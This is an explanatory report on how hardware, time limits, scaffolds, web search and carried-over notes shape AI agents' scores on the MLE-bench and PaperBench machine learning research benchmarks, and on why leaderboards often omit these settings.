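# Undisclosed and Inconsistent Environment Settings in Machine Learning Research Benchmarks

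## The two benchmarks and the settings that shape a score

An agent benchmark for machine learning research measures how much of a machine learning researcher's work an AI system can do on its own. It consists of a fixed set of research or engineering tasks and a way of grading the results. OpenAI published two well-known ones. MLE-bench (2024) consists of data science competitions, and PaperBench (2025) consists of research papers to replicate. Because a system that does this work well could speed up AI development itself, OpenAI's researchers proposed both as measures for AI companies' safety frameworks, which are the companies' policies for handling more capable models.

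The benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take many steps, such as running code and reading files. This software is called the scaffold, or "harness" in many papers. It prompts the model, runs the code the model writes, passes back the output and organises the attempts. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 923,158 evaluation records from 30 benchmarks, defines an agent as a pair of model and scaffold because the same model can get quite different results under different scaffolds. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task.

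### Why the machine is part of the task

Unlike a question-and-answer test, MLE-bench has an agent work on a prediction problem for hours. The agent reads a description of the problem, looks through the data, and writes a script that trains a model. It then repeatedly runs the script, checks how well the trained model does, and changes the script. Each script needs memory and processor time. A faster GPU (the type of chip on which most neural networks train) lets the agent finish more experiments before the deadline, and a GPU with more memory can hold larger models.

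According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, two agents with different resource budgets and time limits "aren't taking the same test". In one example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, some models start a statistics task by installing the usual Python data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The memory limit therefore partly determines which approach succeeds. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) saw similar failures in *MLE-bench*, where agents ran commands that overloaded the disk or memory, so the system killed the process and the run ended early.

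Some gaps between scores have causes other than the machine. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* rates the effect of the execution environment as moderate compared with that of the scaffold, and usually small unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat. Its examples are mostly question-answering and software-repair benchmarks, where the agent doesn't train anything, so this ranking may not hold on MLE-bench.

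### MLE-bench

Kaggle hosts machine learning competitions in which entrants get a dataset, submit predictions for a test set whose answers they cannot see, and are ranked on a leaderboard. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions, excluded those organised by community members, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75, plus seven for developing agents. They sorted the 75 by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. Of these, 22 are Low complexity (under two hours), 38 Medium (two to ten hours) and 15 High (more than ten hours). The 22 Low competitions also form MLE-bench Lite, a benchmark that is cheaper to run.

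The agent submits a file of predictions. Grading code scores the file against the hidden answers and finds where that score would have ranked on the human leaderboard. Kaggle's rules then determine whether it would have earned a medal. At least a bronze goes to the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 or more teams, and to the top 40% in those with fewer than 100. The main metric is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the agent's submission would have earned a medal. The highest medal rate in the 2024 paper was 16.9%, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions.

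The medal rate is a coarse measure because it only records whether a score passes a threshold. *MLE-World* (2026), a project on predicting the outcomes of machine learning experiments, compares several agents on a subset of the tasks. One of them, plain AIDE, won gold twice as often as another, Fusion (11.8% against 5.9%). Yet Fusion produced valid submissions more often (96.1% against 78.4%) and on average placed about ten percentile points higher on the human leaderboards.

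Agents' results also vary from one run to the next, so teams run the benchmark several times. Researchers call repeated runs of the same task seeds, though "one seed" can also mean one pass through all the tasks. The benchmark's maintainers recommend running at least three seeds and reporting the mean plus or minus one standard error, which estimates how far the mean would move if the team repeated the experiment. Three seeds on 75 tasks make 225 runs, so one medal changes the medal rate by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for the 66 runs on Lite.

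### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives a paper and has to write code that reproduces its results, without looking at the original authors' code. The evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh machine and grade the outcome against a rubric they wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree whose leaves are pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the root is the replication score.

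Grading one attempt can take a human expert tens of hours, so a language model, called the judge, does it instead. The judge in the original experiments, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grading (F1 combines the share of its passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds, and 1 is perfect). The judge is not deterministic, so the same submission can receive slightly different marks when graded again. A lighter variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips running the code, and the judge grades only whether the code looks correct.

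### What goes into a score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the joint result of a model M and a harness H. For machine learning research two factors are too few. A fuller version is:

score = f(M, H, E, R, G) + ε

- **M** is the model, including the company that serves it. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different providers on a question-answering test, the scores differed, in part because some providers returned errors or cut answers short.
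- **H** is the scaffold. In the 2024 experiments the model GPT-4o had a medal rate of 8.7% with AIDE, 4.4% with a general-purpose scaffold called OpenHands and 0.8% with another called MLAB. A recent case is in *MLExpert* (2026), which lists one small open model at 47.0% on Lite under the project's own scaffold and 36.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.
- **E** stands for the environment settings, the conditions a team sets for a run: hardware, time limit, internet access, supplied material and access to the grader.
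- **R** is the selection rule, which decides which of an agent's many candidate solutions becomes the final submission. When Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o with AIDE work for 100 hours, the medal count sometimes fell as time passed, because AIDE's way of picking its best attempt was imperfect.
- **G** is the grader: the test data and medal thresholds on MLE-bench, the rubric and the judge on PaperBench.
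- **ε** is run-to-run noise.

Suppose system A scores higher than system B, and the two differ in their models and in their environment settings but in nothing else. Leaving noise aside, the gap splits into two parts:

S_A − S_B = [f(M_A, E_A) − f(M_B, E_A)] + [f(M_B, E_A) − f(M_B, E_B)]

The first bracket is the advantage of A's model when both models run under A's settings. The second is the amount B's model would gain by moving to A's settings. The published scores give only the sum of the two. Crediting the gap to the model requires either that the second bracket be zero, as it is when the settings are equal, or that it be measured. The same algebra works for any other pair of factors.

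The measurement also has to come from the right model, since a change that helps one model can hurt another. On PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2% under a simple scaffold. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that stopped agents from finishing early and told them to work piece by piece. With it, o1's score rose 11.2 points to 24.4% and Claude's fell 4.9 points to 16.1%, which reversed their ranking, so no single correction for the scaffold could have turned the first pair of scores into the second.

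Zhang and colleagues say that model comparisons should either hold the scaffold fixed or test every model with every scaffold and report how much each factor contributes. They also argue that scaffolds often matter more than models on long tasks. Their evidence for this claim comes largely from software engineering benchmarks and may not transfer, but the rule about comparisons doesn't depend on it.

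Some teams apply the rule to their own results. *Pro² Agent* (2026) lists its agent alongside 14 published MLE-bench systems but describes the list as "system-level context rather than a controlled comparison", because hardware, runtime and parallelism differ. To test its method, the team runs separate experiments against matched variants of its own agent. *Praxist* (2026) goes further, comparing only agents that its team ran on one pool of hardware and keeping those results separate from the public leaderboard.

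Scores are noisy even when the systems being compared are matched. In the 2024 results with AIDE, o1-preview scored 16.9 ± 1.1, GPT-4o 8.7 ± 0.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7.6 ± 1.8. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The 9.3-point gap between o1-preview and Claude has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so it is real. GPT-4o led Claude by only 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so their order could easily be due to chance.

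Small samples make this much worse. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71% from one run on each of seven Lite competitions and compares it with leaderboard entries on the same tasks, including Famou-Agent at 71.43%. These rates are six and five medals out of seven, so the two systems differ by one competition.

A score also depends on how a team counts its runs. *ScienceFlow* (2026) won a medal in at least one run on 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%. It rightly reports that number separately from its headline medal rate, which averages over three runs. The difference can be large. In 2024, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1% when Chan and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts.

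### The default setup and the request to report departures

In the original experiments, each agent had 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. It could send its submission file to a validation server any number of times. The server confirmed that the file was valid or returned an error message, but never gave a score. An agent under the default setup therefore has to estimate its progress from the training data, whereas human entrants on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time.

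A machine's specification does not always show how much of the machine an agent can use. Chan and colleagues ran OpenHands inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and for technical reasons limited its memory to 100 GiB, less than a quarter of what the machine had. They disclose the limit in an appendix. It may have made no difference to the results, because they attribute the weaker scores of OpenHands and MLAB partly to runs that often ended early, sometimes within minutes.

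Other teams don't have to use this setup or report how theirs differs. Section 2.3 of the 2024 paper encourages developers to report the models and scaffold, whether the agent had internet access, the hardware, the runtime, any Kaggle solutions in the agent's prompts, and "other significant deviations" from the paper's experiments. The list is sensible, but it doesn't mention the selection rule or whether any information from the hidden test answers reached the agent during the run. The request covers those only if a team considers them significant deviations.

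The maintainers are no stricter in their instructions for leaderboard submissions. They repeat the time limit and the hardware, call them "not a strict requirement of the benchmark", and ask teams to report any deviations. For Lite, they even suggest that users consider less time or smaller machines to save money, but warn that scores may suffer. PaperBench does not restrict runtime or compute, and likewise only encourages teams to report them.

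### Why teams depart from the defaults

The most obvious reason is the computing time and money required. One seed of MLE-bench takes 24 hours on each of 75 competitions, or 1,800 GPU hours. The recommended three seeds take 5,400 GPU hours, or 225 days on a single GPU. Three seeds of Lite still take 1,584 GPU hours. The language model also costs money. In one seed, o1-preview with AIDE used 127.5 million input tokens (word fragments) and 15 million output tokens. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour run of o1 costs $400 in model fees, which comes to $8,000 for the 20 papers. The judge adds $66 per paper. At those 2025 prices, three seeds cost about $28,000, excluding GPUs.

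Comparing many agents multiplies these figures. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) keeps the A10 and all 75 competitions but allows six hours per run instead of 24. Ten of its configurations have three runs per task, which takes up to 13,500 GPU hours in total. At the default time limit, the same runs could have taken 54,000.

Other teams use the machines they have. The default machine is one that Microsoft rents out through its Azure cloud service, and a laboratory with its own cluster may not own any A10s. *MLExpert* gives each Lite task 12 hours on an H200, a far more powerful GPU, with half the default memory. *DataMaster* (2026) runs Lite on a machine with eight H20 GPUs and lets up to four competitions share each one, so all 22 can run at once. All of these projects state what they changed, and none of the changes looks like an attempt to gain an advantage. The changes also push scores in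 different directions, since a stronger GPU should help an agent, while a shorter deadline or a shared GPU should hurt it.

The reasons can go out of date, however. To save money, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) capped its agents at one hour on PaperBench Code-Dev, because the original PaperBench agents had improved little after the first hour. That was a fair description of early 2025 agents, but newer ones can use more time, at least on MLE-bench, where *ScienceFlow* had medals in 35 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end.

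OpenAI ran into the hardware problem itself when collecting a human baseline for PaperBench. Starace and colleagues hired people with doctoral training in machine learning and planned to give each of them an A10 GPU, but too few A10s were available, so four of the attempts ran on a faster A100. In a footnote, they report the change and explain that they expected it to make no significant difference because the final code still had to run on an A10.

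## Hardware and time limits on the MLE-bench leaderboard

In April 2026, OpenAI's MLE-bench leaderboard listed running times but not hardware, so readers had to check each team's paper or submission notes to find out which machine produced a score. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this for several rivals of their own agent, also called MARS, which they built at Google. The table below combines their hardware details with the leaderboard's scores. The scores for MARS and its larger variant, MARS+, come from the paper, and the first row is the default setup.

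| System | Model | Medal rate (%) | GPU | Virtual cores | RAM (GB) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1 | 1 × A10 | 36 | 440 | 24 |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.3 | 1 × A100 | 36 | 512 | 12 |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1 | 1 × V100 | 12 | 220 | 12 |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 1 × A800 | 64 | 500 | 24 |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7 | 1 × H100 | 24 | 150 | 24 |
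| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.0 | 1 × A100 | 12 | 220 | 24 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4 | 2 × RTX 4090 | 36 | 252 | 24 |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7 | 2 × H100 | 48 | 220 | 24 |

The longest time limit on the leaderboard is 36 hours, for Neo. Most of the newer systems had a faster GPU than the A10, but five of the seven had less RAM than the default, and three had fewer processor cores. Only Famou-Agent exceeded the default on all three, and its margins outside the GPU were modest, with 64 cores (1.8 times the default) and 500 GB of RAM (1.1 times).

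Some of these entries are less definite than they look. Chen and colleagues list Famou-Agent with one A800 (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market) but also note that it evaluates solutions concurrently across distributed computing resources, so it isn't clear how many GPUs worked on one competition at a time. Leeroo's 24 hours is a maximum, since a run also ends when it has cost $200 or won a medal. BenMyoung's *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* lists two machines for Cobra Agent: an A100 with 80 GB of GPU memory and 128 GB of RAM, and an RTX 4060 with 16 GB of GPU memory and 32 GB of RAM. The submission doesn't specify which competitions ran on which machine, which matters because a model that fits easily on the first might not fit on the second.

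### Putting the machines on one scale

A rough way to compare these setups is to multiply the hours by the number of GPUs and by the speed of each GPU relative to the default A10:

compute = hours × GPUs × (peak speed of the GPU ÷ peak speed of an A10)

Nvidia's data sheets give peak speeds for the 16-bit arithmetic that most neural network training uses. Leaving out a special mode for sparse matrices, they are 125 trillion operations per second for the A10 and also for the V100, 312 trillion for the A100, and 989 trillion for the fastest version of the H100. In units of one hour on an A10, three of the entries come to:

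- **R&D-Agent:** 12 × 1 × (125 ÷ 125) = 12
- **MARS:** 24 × 1 × (312 ÷ 125) ≈ 60
- **MARS+:** 24 × 2 × (989 ÷ 125) ≈ 380

MARS+ had about 6 times the nominal compute of MARS and about 32 times that of R&D-Agent. Two H100s are nominally about 16 times as fast as the single V100 used by R&D-Agent, and the difference in time limits doubles that ratio. Against a single A100, the nominal GPU advantage of MARS+ would be only six or seven times.

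The paper doesn't specify which version of the H100 MARS+ used. One version is a slower plug-in card, which Nvidia rates at 756 trillion operations per second. If MARS+ ran on those cards, its total falls from 380 to 290.

The scores don't follow this measure closely. Leeroo and MARS both used Gemini 3 Pro for 24 hours. Leeroo's H100 gave it up to 190 units, compared with 60 for MARS, yet its medal rate was about five points lower. This shows that one can't predict a score from the product, but not that a faster GPU is useless, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

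One reason is that a training script reaches a GPU's peak speed only if data arrives fast enough. An H100 can do about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per second as an A100, but it reads its memory only about twice as fast as the 40 GB A100 that MARS used. Scripts that spend most of their time loading images from disk or preparing tables on the CPU gain even less from the faster GPU. This matters for MARS and R&D-Agent, which had only 12 CPU cores to supply the GPU with data.

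The product also leaves out GPU memory, although extra memory helps only an agent that uses it. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) gave three agents H100s with 80 GB each for medical imaging tasks and found that the agents typically used 10 to 20% of the memory while training. That is 8 to 16 GB, which would have fitted on an A10.

Finally, the GPU often sits idle while the language model generates its reasoning and code, so a slow or overloaded model provider uses up part of the time limit. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) at Meta built a system called AIRA-dojo. They chose DeepSeek R1 partly because they could run it on their own servers and avoid a provider's rate limits. When they used OpenAI's o3, they ran fewer agents in parallel to stay under the limits.

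### What twelve more hours are worth

Comparing one system under two settings is a better test. The closest example on the leaderboard is PiEvolve, from Fractal AI Research, which has two entries. Both ran on one H100 and mainly used Gemini 3 Pro. PiEvolve scored 52.0 ± 0.8% with 12 hours per competition and 61.3 ± 0.8% with 24 hours. The 9.3-point gap has a standard error of about 1.1, so it is much larger than noise would explain. It corresponds to seven more medals across the 75 competitions.

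The gain was largest on the Medium competitions, where the medal rate rose from 45.6% to 58.8%. The rate rose by about six points on Low and about four on High. This may be because twelve hours is enough for most easy competitions and 24 hours is still too little for most hard ones, but the Low and High figures are too uncertain for confidence about the differences.

In April 2026 the leaderboard had 26 entries, and the median gap between neighbouring entries was 1.8 points. PiEvolve's scores with 12-hour and 24-hour limits differed by 9.3 points, more than any of these gaps except the 15 points between first and second place. PiEvolve tied for third place with 24 hours but came seventh with 12, behind Famou-Agent 2.0 and ML-Master 2.0, both of which it beat with the longer limit.

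MLEvolve, the system it tied with at 61.3%, also used Gemini 3 Pro but had only 12 hours. At equal time limits, MLEvolve scored nine points higher, although the two teams' machines may not have been equally powerful.

The 9.3-point gap between PiEvolve's 12-hour and 24-hour scores may not be an exact measure of the effect of twelve more hours. OpenAI notes that both scores count missing runs as failures, so if the 12-hour entry had more missing runs, they would account for some of the gap. The leaderboard also doesn't show whether the 12-hour score comes from separate runs or from the 24-hour runs stopped halfway, which can give different results.

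The same caution applies when a team changes its system and lengthens its runs at the same time. Google's MLE-STAR-Pro scored 38.7% in version 1.0 with 12 hours and 44.0% in version 1.5 with 24 hours, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gain of 5.3 points is smaller than PiEvolve's gain from extra time alone, so the leaderboard gives no evidence that version 1.5 is a better system.

Other teams have measured longer runs directly. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours in 2024, and Chen and colleagues ran MARS with both 4 and 24 hours. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed data. The team tested AIRA2, the successor to AIRA-dojo, after 3, 24 and 72 hours on 30 MLE-bench competitions, 20 of them Medium, with three runs per competition.

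Because these experiments cover different spans, it helps to express each as the points gained per doubling of the time limit:

gain per doubling = (later score − earlier score) ÷ log₂(later hours ÷ earlier hours)

| System and model | GPUs | Hours | Medal rate (%) | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 1 × A10 | 24 → 100 | 8.7 → 11.8 | 1.5 |
| MARS, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 × A100 | 4 → 24 | 28.4 → 43.1 | 5.7 |
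| PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 1 × H100 | 12 → 24 | 52.0 → 61.3 | 9.3 |
| AIRA2, Gemini 3 Pro | 1 × H200 | 3 → 24 | 22.2 → 41.1 | 6.3 |
| AIRA2, Gemini 3 Pro | 1 × H200 | 24 → 72 | 41.1 → 51.1 | 6.3 |
| AIRA2, Gemini 3 Pro | 8 × H200 | 24 → 72 | 57.8 → 61.1 | 2.1 |

The AIRA2 scores each have a standard error of about five points, so its rates are approximate. Still, all three newer systems gained several points per doubling on one GPU, compared with about one and a half for GPT-4o. After the first day, AIRA2 gained much less with eight GPUs than with one, presumably because the eight-GPU runs had already found most of the improvements they would find. As with scaffolds, no single correction for the time limit would work for every system.

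More time does not always help. Kenia and colleagues extended the limit from 24 to 72 hours on four of the 20 ReX-MLE challenges for AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, all using GPT-5. They rank each agent against up to ten of the best human entrants, with the 0th percentile meaning last place. On these four challenges, AIDE's mean percentile fell from 16.5 to 6.3, ML-Master's rose from 0 to 14.5, and R&D-Agent's rose from 25 to 33.3. Of the twelve pairings of agent and challenge, four improved, three got worse and five did not change.

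Kenia and colleagues conclude that more time alone doesn't fix the agents' main failures. That seems right for reaching expert level, but the percentiles don't show some of the agents' progress. On a task of outlining stroke damage in brain scans, ML-Master's overlap score rose from 0.00 to 0.36 and AIDE's from 0.04 to 0.18 with the longer limit. Both stayed in the 0th percentile because the human benchmark was 0.79. On a blood vessel classification task, the paper reports a modest improvement to the 25th percentile for all agents, but in its own 24-hour results AIDE was already at the 33rd and R&D-Agent at the 50th, so only ML-Master improved. Each pairing apparently had only one run, so most of these changes could be chance.

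### Limits inside the time limit

The hours column doesn't show every time limit, because scaffolds often also cap how long a single script may run. The cap was nine hours in the 2024 experiments, and Toledo and colleagues lowered it to four for AIRA-dojo. Their preliminary tests had shown no difference in performance, and the agents produced more working solutions on average with the shorter cap. AIRA2 returned to nine hours. A four-hour cap rules out any solution that needs five hours of training, no matter how much of the 24 hours is left.

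AIDE also normally stops after 500 candidate solutions, even if time remains. For the 100-hour test, Chan and colleagues raised this limit to 5,000, so the gain from 8.7% to 11.8% reflects both the extra time and the higher solution limit. Raising only the time limit would have made no difference to any run that had already reached 500 solutions.

Some agents also plan around the limit. MARS rewards each candidate solution for its validation score and gives a small bonus for speed. At the chosen setting, if two scripts have the same validation score and one runs in a quarter of the time, the faster one gets a reward about 10% higher. Chen and colleagues found that removing this bonus or roughly doubling its strength lowered performance on MLE-bench Lite. They tuned it for a 24-hour limit on an A100, and the best setting could well be different for a longer limit or a faster GPU.

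### Why the first hardware test found nothing

Chan and colleagues also varied the hardware in 2024, again with GPT-4o and AIDE. The agent won medals in 9.1 ± 1.0% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7 ± 0.5% with the standard A10, and 10.2 ± 2.0% with two A10s. None of these differences is larger than the noise. The researchers read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

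OpenAI's instructions cite this hardware experiment, along with the 100-hour one, to support their warning about smaller machines. The hardware experiment doesn't support that warning, but it is also only weak evidence that hardware doesn't matter, for GPT-4o or for later agents.

The test could have missed a real effect. The second GPU's apparent benefit of 1.5 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of more than five points, which is over half of GPT-4o's score.

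GPT-4o also won few medals in the competitions where a GPU would matter most. Its medal rate was about 19% on the Low competitions and 3% on Medium. Many of the Low competitions have small datasets, some of just a few megabytes, and a simple model trained on a CPU can do well on them. Removing the GPU makes little difference to an agent that can't yet build a good image model. Later agents do build such models. In a competition to label museum artworks, AIRA2 combined two large image models and finished ahead of 91% of the human competitors.

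The most important difference is the scaffold. AIDE works on one solution at a time and uses a second GPU only if the language model writes code for it. AIRA2 assigns each GPU to a separate worker, an agent that writes and tests its own solutions. A central program keeps all the solutions in a shared pool and gives each free worker one or two of the better ones to improve or combine. AIRA2 therefore uses the extra GPUs even if the language model never writes code for more than one.

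### AIRA2 on one, four and eight GPUs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran this design with one, four and eight H200s. After 24 hours, the medal rates were 41.1%, 55.6% and 57.8%. The gain from one GPU to eight is 16.7 points, with a standard error of about 7 points if the two results are treated as independent. That probably overstates the uncertainty, because both configurations attempted the same competitions. Going from one GPU to four accounts for 14.5 of the 16.7 points.

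This experiment is the best evidence available that hardware can greatly change a current agent's score. However, it measures the effect of multiplying the whole setup, not just the GPUs. Each worker also has 12 processor cores and 120 GB of RAM, so the eight-GPU version has 96 cores and 960 GB of RAM, with eight agents calling the language model at the same time.

The number of GPUs also changes the ranking. The paper compares AIRA2 with published results from other systems on the same 30 competitions, mainly by mean percentile on the human leaderboard. With one GPU, AIRA2 scores 56.8, behind MARS at 60.4 and MLEvolve at 64.1, both of which used one GPU and the same Gemini 3 Pro model. With eight GPUs, it scores 71.8, ahead of every listed system that used that model. Either result alone would mislead a reader about how the designs compare.

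The paper discloses the extra GPUs and notes that setting aside 20% of the training data for checking solutions puts AIRA2 at a disadvantage. It describes the rival results as 24-hour baselines, but MLEvolve's entry on OpenAI's leaderboard lists 12 hours. More hardware did not guarantee first place. AIRA2 won medals in 72.2% of runs with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight GPUs, while Cobra Agent won medals in 78.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a smaller model, on what the paper counts as a single GPU.

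How much the extra GPUs help depends on whether the workers share what they find. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested a version in which eight workers started every solution from scratch, and the system submitted the best one. It improved quickly at first and then levelled off. After 72 hours its medal rate was 47.1%, compared with 51.1% for the normal system on one GPU. The difference is within the noise, but the eight-GPU version used eight times as many GPU-hours, so GPU-hours would have been a poor predictor of their medal rates.

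For the normal system, total GPU-hours are a better guide to performance. With 24 GPU-hours, eight GPUs running for 3 hours reached a mean percentile of 59.9 and a medal rate of 38.9%, and one GPU running for 24 hours reached 56.8 and 41.1%. The paper reports that the eight-GPU version had a clearer advantage with larger budgets, scoring 7.5 percentile points higher at 144 GPU-hours.

The researchers fitted a formula to the mean percentile P for N GPUs and t hours:

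P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With base-10 logarithms, the formula comes close to the measured results. It gives about 57 for one GPU and 24 hours. Doubling the time raises that to 61, while adding a second GPU instead raises it to 64, though both options use 48 GPU-hours. A leaderboard that shows hours but not GPUs would therefore leave out the setting that matters more for this system.

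The constants don't apply to other systems, and they apply only partly to other models. The team had to refit two of the three constants when it switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight GPUs, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.6 percentile points between 24 and 72 hours, compared with 4.2 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### When the hardware and the system change together

MARS+ differs from MARS in both hardware and search method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hardware. MARS explores one tree of candidate solutions on an A100 GPU and 12 CPU cores, while MARS+ explores two trees at once on two H100s and 48 cores. The medal rate rose from 56.0 ± 1.5% to 62.7 ± 0.8%, a gap of 6.7 points with a standard error of 1.7. The gain is real, but it could come from the faster GPUs, the second tree, the extra cores or some combination. The paper doesn't include a run of the single-tree version on one H100, which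 would partly separate these effects.

The same problem arises with AIDE, an older agent. Toledo and colleagues rebuilt it in their own environment, AIRA-dojo, and report that it scored 10.68 points above the published result. They attribute the improvement to the environment, which has an H200 GPU instead of an A10, less RAM, the shorter cap on each script and a large set of preinstalled software. The language model probably changed too. AIDE's best published score used o1-preview, which OpenAI had since retired, while Toledo and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 and o3. The difference is larger than most gaps on the leaderboard, and it isn't possible to tell how much of it comes from the hardware.

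Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparison by running AIDE and AIRA-dojo themselves, on the same A100 machine and with the same models as MARS. With Gemini 3 Pro and 24 hours, AIDE won medals in 32.4% of competitions, AIRA-dojo in 37.8% and MARS in 56.0%. Hardware can't explain this gap. They also ran a comparison with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which MARS scored 28.4% after only four hours, while AIDE scored 23.1% and AIRA-dojo 24.4% after 24 hours.

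## Web search, stored solutions and notes carried over between runs

Outside knowledge, meaning any information beyond the task files and the model's training, affects which experiments an agent tries first. It can come from web searches the agent runs while it works, a library of recommendations its developers load beforehand, or notes the system keeps from earlier attempts at the same or similar tasks.

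MLE-bench's competitions are over, and successful entrants often posted their code and explained their methods on Kaggle or GitHub. A few minutes of reading could therefore replace hours of experiments, so MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing solutions online. The rule doesn't ban internet access or mention advice that someone else has drawn from those solutions.

### Searching the web during a run

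MLE-STAR, the system behind Google's MLE-STAR-Pro entries, searches the web before it writes its first solution (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *MLE-STAR*, 2025). One component reads the task description and uses Google Search to find four suitable models, each with example code. Another writes a script around each model and scores it on validation data. The system starts from the best script and merges in the others, one at a time, until the validation score stops improving.

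MLE-STAR searches the web for methods because language models tend to choose familiar, dated ones. For a competition on classifying toxic comments, the language models proposed logistic regression. On image classification, AIDE mostly used ResNet, a 2015 design, while MLE-STAR mostly used newer designs such as EfficientNet.

It's hard to tell how much web search adds to MLE-STAR's score. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9 ± 6.2% of the Lite competitions and AIDE in 25.8 ± 5.4%. But MLE-STAR also refines its code differently from AIDE and combines several solutions at the end. Without the combining step, it scored 37.9 ± 6.0%. That is still 12.1 points above AIDE, but the gap has a standard error of about 8, so the search and refinement together may have made little difference.

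A reader judging a result like this would need to know which search engine the agent used and when, whether the team blocked Kaggle and GitHub, and which pages the agent opened. A query based on a competition's description can easily return pages about that competition. Nam and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the model may have been trained on Kaggle discussions. They had a language model compare MLE-STAR's solutions with those discussions, and it rated the solutions sufficiently novel. This is a useful check on the finished solutions, but it doesn't show which pages the search returned.

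### A library prepared in advance

*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan et al., 2026) gets its outside knowledge from a library of recommended models, sorted by type of task, with short instructions for using each one. Du, Yan and colleagues compiled the library from open-source repositories and competition platforms. At the start of a run, the system matches keywords in the task description against the library and gives the relevant entries to the agent that writes the first solution.

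MLEvolve also records what it tries during the run and how well each attempt works, and it consults these records later. Because the records come from the run itself, they aren't outside knowledge. When Du and colleagues removed both the library and the records, the medal rate on Lite fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, or from 18 competitions to 15. This test doesn't separate the library's contribution from that of the records.

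A library is harder to check than a web search, because the log of a run may show the recommendation but not where it came from. A reader would need to see the library itself and the source of each entry, and to know whether the developers wrote or revised it with the benchmark's competitions in mind. A general list of good image models is much like a textbook, but an entry based on the winning solution to one of the 75 competitions gives away part of the answer, even if the agent never visits Kaggle.

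The main results table in *MLEvolve* gives each system's model and running time but has no column for outside knowledge. The table lists MLEvolve alongside AIDE, which relies on the knowledge its language model acquired in training.

A yes-or-no column would not be enough, since some systems mix several kinds of material. The Leeroo entry on the leaderboard comes from a system called KAPSO, whose knowledge store takes in code repositories, internal playbooks, documentation, scientific papers and web search results (Nadafian, Mohammadshahi and Yazdani, *KAPSO*, 2026). ML-Master 2.0 retrieves what *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) calls "relevant prior wisdom" before it writes any code. Both systems would get a "yes", but the reader would still not know whether the material included solutions to the test competitions.

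### Notes from earlier attempts

HASTE, a system from the University of Alberta, carries lessons from one competition to the next. It is the most informative of the three cases because *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) reports its results from before and after it accumulated lessons.

After each competition, HASTE's language model reviews its experiments and writes two to five lessons about what worked and what failed. A coordinating agent decides whether each lesson applies only to that competition, to a whole domain such as vision, or to machine learning in general. It rewrites the broader lessons without competition names or exact scores. One lesson, from a competition on detecting insults, was that the model DeBERTa-v3-base is the best starting point for text classification with a 12-hour limit. HASTE later used this lesson in two other text competitions. The final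 store had 159 entries, of which 108 were about single competitions, 46 about domains and 5 about machine learning in general.

Kim and colleagues ran HASTE on the 22 Lite competitions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 12 hours per attempt. The first attempts won medals in nine competitions (40.9%). The team then reran the 13 failures with the domain and general lessons loaded, and eight of them won medals, bringing the combined total to 17 of 22 (77.3%).

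The first figure is therefore the share of competitions that HASTE won at the first attempt, and the second is the share it won in up to two attempts. The team didn't rerun the nine successes, so the second round could only raise the total. An agent with no memory would also gain from a second attempt at the competitions it failed, as o1-preview gained from extra attempts in 2024.

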